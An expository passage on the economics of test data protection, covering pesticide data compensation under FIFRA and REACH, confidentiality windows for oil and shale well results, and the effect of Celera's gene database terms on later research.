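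Since 1996 an originator has been able to extend its ten years of exclusivity by up to three, gaining one year for every three minor uses it adds within seven years of the first registration. Minor uses are typically crops grown on too little land for sales to cover the cost of testing. Like the six-month extension for studying drugs in children, this one is worth most to companies with large sales from other uses. But EPA can withdraw it if the company stops selling the pesticide for the minor uses, a condition the drug extension doesn't have.

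A follower that wants to rely on someone else's tests lists the studies it needs or cites everything relevant in EPA's files. It sends the originator an offer to pay and certifies to EPA that it has done so. EPA can then register the product while the two companies argue about the price. If they have not agreed after 90 days, either can demand arbitration. A follower loses its registration if it refuses to take part or to pay what the arbitrators decide, and an originator that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. A court can set aside the arbitrators' decision only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

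Nobody has to pay to use studies in the public literature or tests that the government ran. If a company and a government agency paid for a study together, the company can charge rivals for the part it funded, but it gets no exclusivity.

### Are test results property?

The large companies spent years trying to have the law struck down. In *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), Mobay claimed before a federal court in Pennsylvania that companies would stop developing pesticides if competitors could use their data to register products. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental tests, also sued. It argued that when EPA used or published those tests, the government was taking its property without just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. A lower court agreed and barred EPA from applying the rules. EPA appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court,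 which decided *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* in 1984.

The justices accepted that test data can be property. Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, treats trade secrets as property, and a company can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust much as it could a building. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, and the owner loses that power by telling people who have no duty to keep it secret.

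Whether the government had taken this property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said | Is EPA's use or disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about EPA's use of the data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA would keep trade secrets confidential and not use them for rivals | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data as trade secrets and arbitration did not make up the loss |
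| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could publish the data and, after ten years, use them for rivals | No |

For the middle period, Monsanto still had to go through arbitration first. If the payment was less than the data's loss in market value, Monsanto could claim the rest from the federal government. The justices also rejected the argument that EPA was taking from one company merely to enrich another. They found a sufficient public purpose in Congress's aim of avoiding duplicate research and bringing products to market sooner.

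A company's property right in test data extends about as far as the government's promise at the time the company submitted the data. A legislature can set almost any sensible terms for future data, but it may have to compensate companies if it breaks an explicit promise about data the government already holds. This partly answers Durvasula and Ouellette's worry that governments could take back data exclusivity more easily than patents.

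The decision also contains a little evidence against Mobay's prediction, since Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978. But this is one company over a few years, and the new ingredients it was developing had ten years of exclusivity, so it is weak evidence of what compensation alone would do.

Thirteen large companies then challenged the arbitration in the *Union Carbide* case. They objected that Article III of the Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure, yet Congress had handed these disputes to private arbitrators with hardly any court review. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. The right to payment came from FIFRA, not ordinary contract law, so Congress had more freedom to decide how to settle disputes about it. The companies had also chosen to seek registration, and the scheme needed a way to divide the cost of safety tests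 on dangerous products.

### Who may read the tests

The 1978 law lets the public read the health, safety and environmental data on registered pesticides, even if the originator regards them as trade secrets. It still protects manufacturing and quality-control processes, and certain details about inert ingredients (those that dissolve, dilute or stabilise the active one). EPA can release these only if it finds that doing so is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. The lower court in Monsanto's case thought the public didn't need the health, safety and environmental data because people could trust EPA's decision to register a product. The Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how much to disclose.

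Congress barred EPA from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the originator consents. People who request the data must affirm that they do not represent such a company. Without this restriction, a competitor could submit an originator's file in a country that demands full test results and pay nothing, because American rules on reliance do not apply abroad. Drug companies have the same fear about the trial reports that EMA publishes.

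Restricting who gets the file probably protects the originator better than EMA's terms of use do, though it relies on requesters telling the truth. It also keeps the data from scientists at rival companies, who may be among those best able to find mistakes in them. An academic toxicologist or an environmental group can still check the tests, which matters more if the aim is to keep a check on EPA.

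### What were the butylate tests worth?

The first arbitration under the 1978 law concerned butylate, a weedkiller for corn. Stauffer Chemical patented it in 1959 and first registered it in 1968, and the patent expired in 1976. PPG Industries later applied to register its own butylate, relying on Stauffer's tests. The companies could not agree on a price. The arbitrators heard months of testimony, which filled 2,700 pages, and ruled in June 1983.

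They found that the tests that counted had cost Stauffer $2.93 million in 1983 dollars, and ordered PPG to pay half, or $1.465 million. They also decided that PPG had gained by entering the market about five years earlier than it could have with tests of its own. For this, PPG had to pay 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, on every pound of butylate it sold from 1983 to 1992. The arbitrators expected PPG to sell about 47 million pounds in the first five years. At that rate, ten years of sales would bring Stauffer about

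94.5 million pounds × $0.15 = $14.2 million.

Stauffer said the total was still about $50 million too low. Other methods would have produced very different prices for the same tests. The first two rows below assume, for illustration, that PPG had a tenth of the butylate market.

| Method | PPG pays |
|---|---|
| Split the cost by market share | $0.29 million |
| The small companies' 1977 proposal: up to 1.5 times the cost, split by market share | At most $0.44 million |
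| Split the cost equally | $1.47 million |
| The award: half the cost, plus 15 cents a pound | About $15.6 million |
| Stauffer's claim | About $65 million |

PPG asked a court to throw out the award of 15 cents a pound, arguing that FIFRA allowed arbitrators to share only the cost of the tests. The law review note agreed, citing Senator Leahy's reference to the originator's right to recover its "data generation costs" and a Justice Department warning that originators might price their data "out of reach of small competing manufacturers". But in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against PPG on this point. The 1972 law had provided for "reasonable compensation for producing the test data", and in 1978 Congress kept the requirement of compensation but deleted the rest of the phrase. The judge concluded that Congress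 had deliberately let the arbitrators choose how to calculate compensation.

That seems the better reading of the statute, but the award was still hard to justify. The arbitrators reasoned that Stauffer had lost profits while testing delayed its own launch. However, Stauffer had been selling butylate since 1968, and the tests that counted were ones it had submitted after 1969. Some were older tests it had resubmitted, but the rest cannot have delayed a product that was already on sale. It was also strange to charge PPG for its five-year gain. PPG would have lost those five years only if it had repeated the tests, and Congress had introduced data sharing so that nobody would have to. A follower that pays the full value of early entry gives the originator much of what exclusivity would have earned it.

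Charging followers only a share of the test costs also has a weakness. They copy products that sell, so they never help to pay for testing the ones that fail. A company may screen thousands of chemicals for each one it sells, although most drop out before the expensive tests. Arbitrators can allow for these failures by adding a risk premium. If half of all pesticides failed after full testing, for example, arbitrators could double the cost of the butylate tests to $5.86 million and charge PPG half of that, $2.93 million, which is still less than a fifth of the actual award.

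Under a charge per pound, PPG pays less if it sells less, so nobody has to predict its sales correctly. But unlike a fixed sum, the charge raises the cost of supplying each extra pound, and farmers probably pay part of that increase.

Later arbitrators have often based their awards on a share of the testing cost, sometimes in proportion to sales, according to *Protection of Pharmaceutical Test Data* (Rius Sanjuan, Love and Weissman, 2006), a paper for KEI. In *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), a court confirmed that judges can enforce an award. Companies with a contract can still end up in court over who bears the cost. Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs* describes a 2016 case in which Drexel could recover from Albaugh only what it had paid before their contract ended, and none of its lawyers' or arbitration fees.

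### Sharing animal tests in Europe

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007 and bases payment for another company's data only on what the data cost to produce. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. If someone has already tested the substance on vertebrate animals, a newcomer must ask for that study and may not repeat it. For other studies, it can ask for the existing one or run its own. The law grants no initial period of exclusivity, and after twelve years newcomers can rely on the submitted study summaries for free.

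The companies must make every effort to agree on a fair and transparent division of the cost, and newcomers have to pay only for the information they need. If the talks fail, the agency looks at how hard each side tried, and it can let the newcomer use the animal study without the owner's agreement. The agency does not set the price, but the owner can claim a share of the cost in a national court.

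Small companies complained about what they were being charged, and rules adopted in 2016 now require an itemised bill and a way of refunding earlier participants when others join. If the companies cannot agree on how to split the cost, they pay equal shares. Three companies that share a €300,000 study pay €100,000 each. When a fourth joins, it pays €75,000, and each of the others gets €25,000 back. Companies do not pay for having entered the market sooner, which is what most of the butylate award was for.

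REACH can work without exclusivity partly because many of the chemicals it covers had already been on sale for decades when the law arrived. Companies needed test data to keep selling to their existing customers, and sharing it reduced the cost for everyone. A company deciding whether to invent a new pesticide has no sales to lose, so a partial refund of its costs if competitors enter the market later would be a much weaker reason to begin.

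### The same rule for medicines?

Critics of data exclusivity for medicines have proposed a version of the pesticide rule, mainly for poorer countries that the United States was pressing to adopt exclusivity. Reichman (2009), in *Rethinking the Role of Clinical Trial Data in International Intellectual Property Law*, calls it a "take and pay" rule. Generic makers could enter the market at once but would pay for the data, which would answer the complaint about free riding. American negotiators had proposed a similar rule in the late 1980s, under which a rival could use secret test data with the owner's consent, after a period of exclusivity, or on payment of the data's reasonable value.

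Rius Sanjuan and colleagues would drop the ten years of exclusivity. A generic maker could rely on the originator's trials from the first day, and would pay for three to five years. It would pay either 4 percent of its sales or a share of the trial costs that matched its share of the world market. To claim the money under their model law, the originator would have to publish its costs, with independent verification, and to have won approval in the country within a year of its first approval abroad. In their example, the trials cost $50 million, the payments run for five years, and the generic maker has 0.1 percent of world sales. It owes

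$50 million × 1/5 × 0.001 = $10,000 a year.

Unlike cost sharing, a royalty pays most for the best-selling drugs, whatever their trials cost. If the drug in the example sells $1 billion a year worldwide, the generic maker's sales are $1 million, and a 4 percent royalty costs it $40,000, four times its $10,000 share of the costs. If the drug sells only $100 million, the generic maker's sales are $100,000 and the royalty is $4,000, but its share of the costs is still $10,000.

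Reichman nevertheless prefers a royalty because nobody has found a reliable way to establish what a company's trials really cost, or how much of that cost it has already recovered in rich countries. The royalty would be 1 to 4 percent, depending on the country's income, and would last no more than five years. There is a precedent for using a rough figure, since Canada charged a standard 4 percent for compulsory licences on drug patents until 1992. Weissman has suggested that an originator with a valid patent in the country should get nothing extra.

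The usual objection is that arbitration is slow and its price unpredictable. The large pesticide companies warned in 1977 that setting compensation would be "an administrative nightmare", and the butylate case, which was still in court three years after the award, did little to prove them wrong. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues point out that a slow decision does not delay competition, because the follower can sell its product while the arbitrators work. But the follower still does not know what it will owe. PPG entered the market without knowing whether it would owe one million dollars or sixty-five million. A small company might not survive the higher figure, and fear of it could keep such a company out of a market the law allows it to enter. A fixed royalty largely solves this problem, but it pays too much for some trials and too little for others.

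The more serious difficulty is that the payments would be small. Suppose a drug with no patent sells $1 billion a year in the United States, and generics take the whole market at a fifth of the price. Their sales are then $200 million, and a 4 percent royalty brings the originator $8 million a year, or $40 million over five years. That would not pay for the large trials of a new drug. The shortfall hardly matters in a country like Jordan, where sales have little effect on whether companies run trials. South Korea's trade agreement with Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland already allows either side to choose compensation over exclusivity. But a large, rich country that let generics in from the first day would need another way to pay for trials, such as patents or public money. FIFRA avoids the problem for new pesticides by giving the originator ten years of exclusive use before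 anyone else may pay to use its data.

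## Oil wells: how long should results stay confidential?

A pesticide maker needs a regulator's approval to sell, so the law can stop it from relying on a rival's tests. But an oil company needs nobody's permission to drill somewhere else after hearing that its neighbour's well was dry, so the neighbour can protect its result only by keeping it secret. Governments often allow this for a limited time, called a confidentiality window, and then publish the result.

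An exploration well shows whether there is oil or gas at one spot and gives strong clues about the surrounding area. Décaire and Wittry (2021), in *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, found that firms delay projects to learn from their peers, and that the losses from waiting cancel out the gains from choosing better projects. A longer confidentiality period discourages this waiting but worsens the duplicate drilling that Rowland and Hann warned about. Hodgson measured both effects in British waters from 1964 to 1990. Covert and Sweeney (2022), in *Secrecy Rules and Exploratory Investment*, compared two American states with different confidentiality periods during the shale gas boom.

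### What neighbours learn from a well

The British government divided the North Sea into blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres and licensed them to oil companies. A company drilled exploration wells on its block and, if they found enough oil, built a production platform. By Hodgson's estimates, an exploration well cost $36 million on average and a platform $870 million, so companies wanted plenty of evidence before building. They drilled about ten exploration wells per block on the blocks they developed, and 44 percent of those wells found oil, compared with 13 percent on the other blocks they explored. Companies could officially keep most results secret for five years, but the government released them in batches and often late, so results stayed secret for closer to six years on average.

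Before any drilling, a well had about a one in five chance of finding oil. The chances on neighbouring blocks had a correlation of 0.47. A discovery should therefore make companies more optimistic about blocks one or two away, but no farther.

Secrecy was never complete. Companies could trade data, they shared contractors and part-owners, and a successful well might lead to visible activity around the site. Nobody recorded which results leaked, so Hodgson inferred the leakage from how companies behaved. Suppose a company is ten percentage points more likely to drill again after its own well succeeds than after it fails, but the difference is only 6.4 points when the well is a rival's. If the company reacts the same way to every result it knows, it must have known the rival's result 64 percent of the time, which is also Hodgson's estimate from the real drilling records. That estimate may be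 too low, because a company learns more from its own well than whether it struck oil, and so may react more strongly to it.

### Waiting and wasted wells

In Hodgson's model, a company decides each month whether to drill an exploration well and whether to develop a block. The company weighs the cost of drilling now against the chance of soon learning something useful from a neighbour's well. Hodgson chose the costs that best reproduced the companies' actual behaviour, then simulated the same 26 years under different conditions.

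To remove free riding, Hodgson simulated companies that believed nobody else would ever drill and that confidential results would never become public. With no reason to wait, they explored about a year and a half earlier. Industry surplus, the revenue of the companies and the government minus the cost of exploration and production, rose by 52 percent. A rule change alone could not achieve this, because real companies would notice their neighbours drilling.

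To remove wasted wells, Hodgson simulated companies that saw every result immediately but kept drilling as if results still leaked only 64 percent of the time. Surplus rose by 24 percent because companies found the productive blocks faster and spent less on hopeless ones.

The table gives averages over 40 simulations. Discounting income back to 1964 raises the two gains to 73 and 30 percent, because much of the benefit comes from producing oil sooner.

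| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Discounted surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 1,554 | 34 | $5.35 billion |
| No free riding | 1,675 | 56 | $9.27 billion |
| Full information, drilling habits unchanged | 1,574 | 39 | $6.96 billion |
| Full information, companies adapt | 1,557 | 37 | $4.72 billion |
| Companies share results and maximise joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | $13.02 billion |

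Free riding cost the industry more than secrecy did. These figures depend heavily on how many blocks the companies develop, which is the model's main weakness. Hodgson had data on few developments, and the simulated companies develop fewer blocks than the real ones did.

### Why zero and seven and a half years both beat five

Hodgson also simulated windows of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 years, this time letting companies adapt to each one. The zero-year window produced the largest discounted surplus, $6.85 billion, which was 28 percent more than the five-year window. However, the 7.5-year window did better than both the five-year and ten-year windows.

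Publishing results immediately encourages companies to wait for each other's results, but they already had good reason to wait because they learned most results through leaks. The number of exploration wells therefore fell by only about 2.5 percent. Each exploration well led to 11.6 percent more development, because companies could use all the results when choosing sites. Together, these effects suggest roughly 9 percent more developed blocks (0.975 × 1.116 = 1.088), though this is only approximate because Hodgson measured each effect while holding the other constant.

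A longer window discourages free riding by delaying any result that does not leak. At the model's discount factor of 0.9 a year, a result worth $100 million on release is worth $59 million today if release is five years away, $45 million if it is seven and a half, and $35 million if it is ten. Extending the window from five years to seven and a half cuts the value of waiting by $14 million, but extending it to ten cuts only another $10 million. A longer window also leads companies to drill more wells where a rival has already found nothing. After about seven and a half years, the cost of these extra wasted wells outweighs the benefit of discouraging companies from waiting.

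A government that adjusted the confidentiality period in small steps could therefore extend it from five years to seven and a half, find that longer periods were worse, and never discover that no confidentiality was better. The government set the original five years by negotiating with the major oil companies, which resisted any weakening of their rights over well data, rather than by this kind of calculation.

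Another of Hodgson's simulations casts doubt on the 28 percent gain from a window of zero, which weakens the case for publishing everything immediately. In this simulation, companies see every result at once and adapt their drilling, which is almost the same policy, but the discounted surplus is $4.72 billion, 12 percent below the figure for the actual rules. The gap between $4.72 billion and the $6.85 billion for a window of zero is probably too large to be random variation between simulations, because the standard error of the lower figure is around $0.4 billion. Two other simulations, one about oil prices and one about the allocation of blocks, have results that are identical to the last digit, so there may be a copying error somewhere.

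Hodgson's estimate of the best confidentiality window has also changed between drafts. In 2018 Hodgson found that a window of zero was best, with a gain of 57 percent. Covert and Sweeney report that in a 2021 draft the best window was about half the existing length. In the 2024 version it was zero again.

| | 2018 draft | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning a rival's secret result | 37% | 64% |
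| Gain in discounted surplus without free riding | 31% | 73% |
| Gain in discounted surplus with full information | 70% | 30% |
| Gain from a window of zero | 57% | 28% |

Free riding went from the smaller problem to the larger one between the two versions, perhaps partly because Hodgson changed what companies know about each other. In the 2018 model, companies expect rivals to explore every block at the same average rate. In the 2021 model, according to Covert and Sweeney, they cannot tell during the secrecy period whether a rival has drilled at all. In the 2024 model, they know where and when their rivals have drilled, and use this to predict where rivals will drill next and where the oil is. That is more realistic, because an offshore rig is hard to hide. It also gives companies a more definite reason to wait, since they can see that a neighbour has a result that will eventually become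 public.

The change in the leakage estimate also matters, because when more results leak, a change in the window affects fewer of them. But neither change clearly explains why the best window went from zero to about half the existing length, then back to zero. Hodgson's work is good evidence that waiting and secrecy are both expensive, but it does not settle how long the window should be.

### Why companies do not sell their results

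People who worked in the early North Sea industry describe a culture of secrecy, even though a company should be willing to pay for news of a neighbour's dry well if it can save $36 million as a result. Hodgson suggests several reasons for not selling well results. A company may want to keep its data for the next round of licence applications, in which it competes with the same neighbours. The two sides may also disagree about what the data are worth. And a buyer cannot judge the data without seeing them, but once it has seen them it no longer needs to pay.

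Even successful bargaining would solve only part of the problem. *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) showed that companies tend to drill too little where they think a large pool of oil is unlikely, and too much where they think it is likely. Selling information can correct the shortage of drilling if its ownership is clear, but not the excess, because companies still have reasons to hide what they know.

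A government can also give each company adjacent blocks, so that the company keeps more of the benefit from its own wells and has fewer neighbours to wait for. Hodgson simulated rearranging the licences this way, which raised the average number of neighbouring blocks held by the same company from 1.64 to 2.01. Companies developed 14 percent more blocks, and discounted surplus rose by 4 percent, although these are among the figures that also appear for another simulation. Companies may not want such licences, because if all their blocks are in one area, they could all be dry.

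The British government also required companies to drill, but not much. In the most sought-after areas during the 1970s, companies typically had to drill three exploration wells for every seven blocks within four or six years. In nearly a quarter of the blocks they ever explored, companies drilled the first well after the deadline. Later wells had no deadline, although companies needed about ten before they could decide whether to build a platform.

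### Secrecy in Pennsylvania, disclosure in West Virginia

In the 2000s, new drilling methods made it profitable to extract gas from the shale under Pennsylvania and West Virginia, but nobody knew exactly where the good sites were. Both states required companies to report their results to a regulator. Pennsylvania kept the reports secret for five years, about as long as a company's lease lasted, so neighbouring companies usually learned the results too late to use them. West Virginia published its reports after one year. Covert and Sweeney treat Pennsylvania's rule as complete secrecy and West Virginia's as full disclosure.

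In the model, two neighbouring firms can each drill now, drill later or not drill at all. Each has its own imperfect estimate of how much gas there is, and drills immediately if that estimate is high enough. Under full disclosure, a firm that waits while its neighbour drills learns exactly what the neighbour found. Under complete secrecy, it sees only the rig, from which it can infer that the neighbour's estimate was high. Waiting is therefore less useful under secrecy, so firms are more likely to drill early.

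Near the border, the companies drilled much as the model predicts. Covert and Sweeney divided the land into squares one mile across and compared those within ten miles of the border, where the rock on both sides is similar. They matched squares by their position along the border and kept only those where companies had leased at least a third of the land by the end of 2005. By the end of 2010, Pennsylvania had about 2.4 times as many wells per square mile as West Virginia. Its gas output per square mile was only about 27 percent higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. These estimates imply that the average Pennsylvania well produced about half as much gas as the average West Virginia well.

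The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on which squares are included. Pennsylvania squares were slightly less likely to have a well if the sample includes all land that companies had leased by 2020. Second, West Virginia taxed gas production at 5 percent, while Pennsylvania did not tax it. A tax makes poor sites unprofitable, so West Virginia could have had fewer and better wells even if both states had had the same secrecy rules. Comparing Pennsylvania before and after it abolished secrecy in 2010 is also difficult, because the state introduced a fee on wells soon afterward.

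Covert and Sweeney therefore fitted their model to each state separately, allowing for the tax, and simulated both rules. In Pennsylvania, expected profit per drilling opportunity was $45,471 under complete secrecy and $67,806 under full disclosure, an increase of 49 percent. In West Virginia, the increase was 160 percent. The gains are large because firms knew very little before they drilled, so the result from an actual well was much more informative than a forecast. The model estimated that noise made up 87 percent of the variation in firms' own forecasts in Pennsylvania and 99 percent in West Virginia.

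The West Virginia estimate is much less reliable. Companies had drilled only about 23 of the 284 squares it is based on, and the data cannot show whether firms there acted as if well results were disclosed or kept secret. In Pennsylvania, where companies had drilled about 100 of 1,227 squares, the secrecy model clearly fits better.

The model may also understate free riding, because it has only two firms and allows them to wait only once. In the bandit models, many firms can keep waiting for each other. Even with two firms, secrecy can be better than full disclosure if the firms are patient enough. In one numerical example, full disclosure is better unless profit next period is worth more than 97 percent of the same profit today.

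### Publishing only whether a well is very good

A regulator can also publish only part of a result. Covert and Sweeney considered a rule under which the regulator announces only whether a well's output is above a threshold. They proved that if the threshold is high enough, firms that wait get useful information, and any firm that would have drilled early under complete secrecy still does.

To see why, take a firm that, under complete secrecy, would be equally happy to drill now or wait. If it waits and sees its neighbour drill, it drills too. Suppose it then has a 20 percent chance of a very good site that earns $10 million, a 40 percent chance of a fair site that earns $3 million, and a 40 percent chance of a poor site that loses $3 million. On average it makes $2 million.

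Suppose the regulator announces whether the neighbour's well was very good. If it was, the firm drills, as it would have without the announcement. If it wasn't, the firm's site is equally likely to be fair or poor, so the firm makes nothing on average whether it drills or stays away. The announcement therefore doesn't make waiting more profitable for this firm.

The announcement does help a more doubtful firm, which would have waited anyway. Suppose this firm's chances are 10, 20 and 70 percent. Drilling without information would lose it $0.5 million on average, so it doesn't drill if results are secret. With the announcement, it can wait and drill only if its neighbour's well is very good.

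| Average profit after the neighbour drills | Complete secrecy | "Very good" or not | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm undecided about waiting | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $3.2 million |
| More doubtful firm | $0 | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |

Full disclosure helps both firms after they have waited, but it raises the undecided firm's profit from waiting to $3.2 million, so the undecided firm will wait instead of drilling early.

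Covert and Sweeney estimate that the lowest threshold that does not encourage waiting in Pennsylvania is 4.88 billion cubic feet of gas, which only about one site in 20 would exceed. Given their cost and price estimates, a well needed roughly 3 billion cubic feet to break even, so many profitable wells would count as "not very good". The rule still achieved more than half of the gain from moving to full disclosure in Pennsylvania, and about 40 percent in West Virginia.

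To choose the threshold, a regulator needs some knowledge of drilling costs and of what firms believe about the rock. It can reduce the risk of error by setting the threshold high, because one that is too low encourages firms to wait. A threshold that is too high reveals less than it could, but it does not discourage early drilling and is still better than complete secrecy. But in both states full disclosure did better than any threshold, so the partial rule is mainly useful where free riding is worse than it was there, or where companies would block full publication. A similar rule might suit other evidence that companies now redact, including evidence about AI models.

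### What the driller keeps

Neither study counts the harm that drilling does to other people. Covert and Sweeney acknowledge that gas extraction does significant harm of this kind and that the best disclosure rule would account for it. Counting it could strengthen the case for disclosure in Pennsylvania, where companies drilled many more wells for little extra gas, and each well can bring noise, traffic and pollution. In the North Sea it could weaken the case, because helping companies find and produce more oil also increases carbon emissions.

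In both studies, companies also keep their own oil or gas even after their neighbours learn where it is. A licence or lease gives a company the sole right to drill in its area. If a North Sea reservoir crosses the boundary between two blocks, the rules divide the profit between the companies in proportion. Covert and Sweeney assume that one firm's drilling does not affect its neighbour's gas. A neighbour that finds more oil is unlikely to take the driller's customers, because both sell into a very large market.

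Hodgson points out that a longer confidentiality window in the North Sea helps only by reducing free riding, not by letting companies earn more from what they discover. In other industries, secrecy or exclusivity may do both. A driller that has to publish its results immediately can still sell all its oil, but a drug company whose rivals could rely on its trials from the first day might lose most of its sales to cheaper copies. Having no confidentiality or exclusivity period could therefore discourage drug trials much more than it discouraged drilling.

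## Celera's gene database and the research that followed

Celera Genomics, an American company that sequenced human genes, had little to sell except its data. It charged for access and required a licence from anyone who wanted to base a product on the data. Celera relied on contracts because data exclusivity would not have helped it, since nobody needs a regulator's approval to study a gene. The protection on each gene ended within two years, when a public project sequenced the same gene. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that this protection reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

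### How Celera sold its data

Sequencing a gene means working out the order of its chemical units, called bases. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began this work in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced that a new company, Celera, would sequence all human genes within three years.

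Celera broke DNA at random into small pieces, read the pieces and used computers to put them back in order. Weitzman reports in *The Celera paper* that the reading took 300 machines nine months. Celera also added the public project's data to its own, free riding on its rival while producing new results. Both groups published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing human genes, while the public project continued until April 2003.

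Celera's terms depended on who wanted the data and why.

| User | Terms | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researcher | Could search the data and publish findings, but not pass the data on or use them commercially | Free |
| University or nonprofit subscriber | Access to the database | $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory |
| Drug company | Access to the database | $5 million to $15 million a year |
| Anyone developing a product from the data | Needed a licence from Celera | Negotiated |

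Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* reports that free users could download only a million bases a week. At that rate, copying all 2.9 billion bases of the genome would have taken about 56 years. Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* says that Celera also kept its sequence out of GenBank, the public database that geneticists normally use. Celera's parent company's 2001 *Annual Report on Form 10-K* explains that Celera feared other firms would copy and resell the data.

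Drug companies subscribed even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said they didn't want to wait.

Like data exclusivity, Celera's contracts could not stop anyone from producing the same results independently. But the contracts also restricted what researchers could build on results they had read, which data exclusivity does not do.

### Fewer papers and fewer tests

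Williams assembled data on 27,882 human genes, 1,682 of which had at first been available only from Celera. A catalogue of genes and inherited traits supplied three measures of later research: the number of papers linking each gene to a trait or disease, whether scientists had found any such link, and whether they were confident of it. A directory of laboratories showed whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on each gene.

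The simplest comparison is with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year Celera released its draft.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes | Shortfall | Shortfall, adjusted for earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, from 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 41% | 16% |
| Any known link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 29% | 28% |
| Well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 37% | 23% |
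| Diagnostic test on offer | 3.0% | 5.4% | 44% | 26% |

The adjustment matters because some of the public project's laboratories first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were probably less promising. To allow for this, Williams counted the papers published on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000, before most of the sequencing, and found that Celera's genes had attracted fewer.

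Williams calculates that Celera's genes would have led to about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests if they had matched the rates for other genes. Those figures use the unadjusted differences between the two groups. With the adjusted differences, the loss is closer to 550 papers and 24 tests.

### Were the genes simply less promising?

Earlier papers are an imperfect guide to a gene's promise, so Williams made two further comparisons. One followed the same genes over time, since a gene's promise stays roughly the same from year to year, while Celera's protection ended on a particular date. During protection, a gene had about 0.11 fewer papers a year, compared with an average of 0.24 papers a year for all genes, and was 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a trait. The number of papers rose in the first year after protection ended and stayed higher. If scientists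 had merely been holding back finished papers, the number would have risen briefly and then fallen.

The other comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it was resequenced, so the second group seems to have had an extra year of protection largely by chance. In 2001 the two groups looked alike. By the middle of the decade they were attracting similar numbers of new papers each year, but the genes released in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a trait. The results are consistent with each extra year of protection putting research on a gene permanently one year behind.

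NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011), a summary of an earlier version of the study, suggests why the groups did not converge. Once scientists know something about a gene, the next discovery about it is easier to make, so they keep studying genes that had a head start.

These two comparisons make it hard to attribute the whole shortfall to poor genes, but they have weaknesses. The gap between the 2002 and 2003 groups was statistically clear in only some years. Williams also had no dates for the diagnostic tests, so the finding about them relies only on the first comparison, where selection is the greatest concern. Besides making Celera's genes free, the public project produced a second sequence, which scientists could check against the first and find in the database they already used. Some of the later research may therefore have come from better data rather than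 from the end of the contracts.

Researchers may also have moved to other genes instead of doing less research. More than 26,000 genes were free, so a scientist who disliked Celera's terms could easily choose one of those. The loss to medicine would then be the difference in value between the dropped project and its replacement, which may be much less than 20 to 30 percent.

### Why licences did not solve the problem

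Celera wanted customers to develop products, since it could charge for the licences. In principle, it should have been able to agree a price with any company that had a profitable idea, but the timing of the negotiation makes this difficult. Suppose a diagnostic test costs $10 million to develop and will earn $16 million. If the two companies negotiate before development and split the $6 million profit, each gets $3 million. If they negotiate after the developer has spent its $10 million, Celera can ask for half of the $16 million. The developer would then lose $2 million overall, so a developer that expects this won't start the project.

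Negotiating early would avoid the loss, but one study Williams cites found that chemical and pharmaceutical companies agreed only 23 percent of their licences at that stage. To negotiate early, a developer had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing genetic tests itself and might copy it. Celera also couldn't know what the test would cost to develop, so it might demand too much.

Academic scientists needed no licence for ordinary research, but some found the terms unclear. One told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many biologists also hoped their work would lead to a product, and they could not be sure when academic research became commercial.

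### Patents on genes did not have the same effect

In those years, American companies and universities could also patent genes. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that on average these patents had no important effect on later research or products. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented, so simply comparing the two groups would have made patents appear to help research. This selection problem ran in the opposite direction from the one in Celera's case.

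Sampat and Williams dealt with this in two ways. They first compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Somebody had thought each of these genes worth an application, so the two groups should be more alike than patented genes and all other genes.

The patent office might still have granted the better applications, so the second design used differences between patent examiners. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, and an application's assignment to an examiner has little to do with how promising the gene is. Suppose lenient examiners grant 60 percent of applications and strict ones 40 percent. If a patent cut research on a gene by 30 percent, genes assigned to lenient examiners would get about 6 percent less research than those assigned to strict ones, relative to the level without patents. Gaessler and Wagner used the make-up of opposition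 panels in a similar way to study drug patents.

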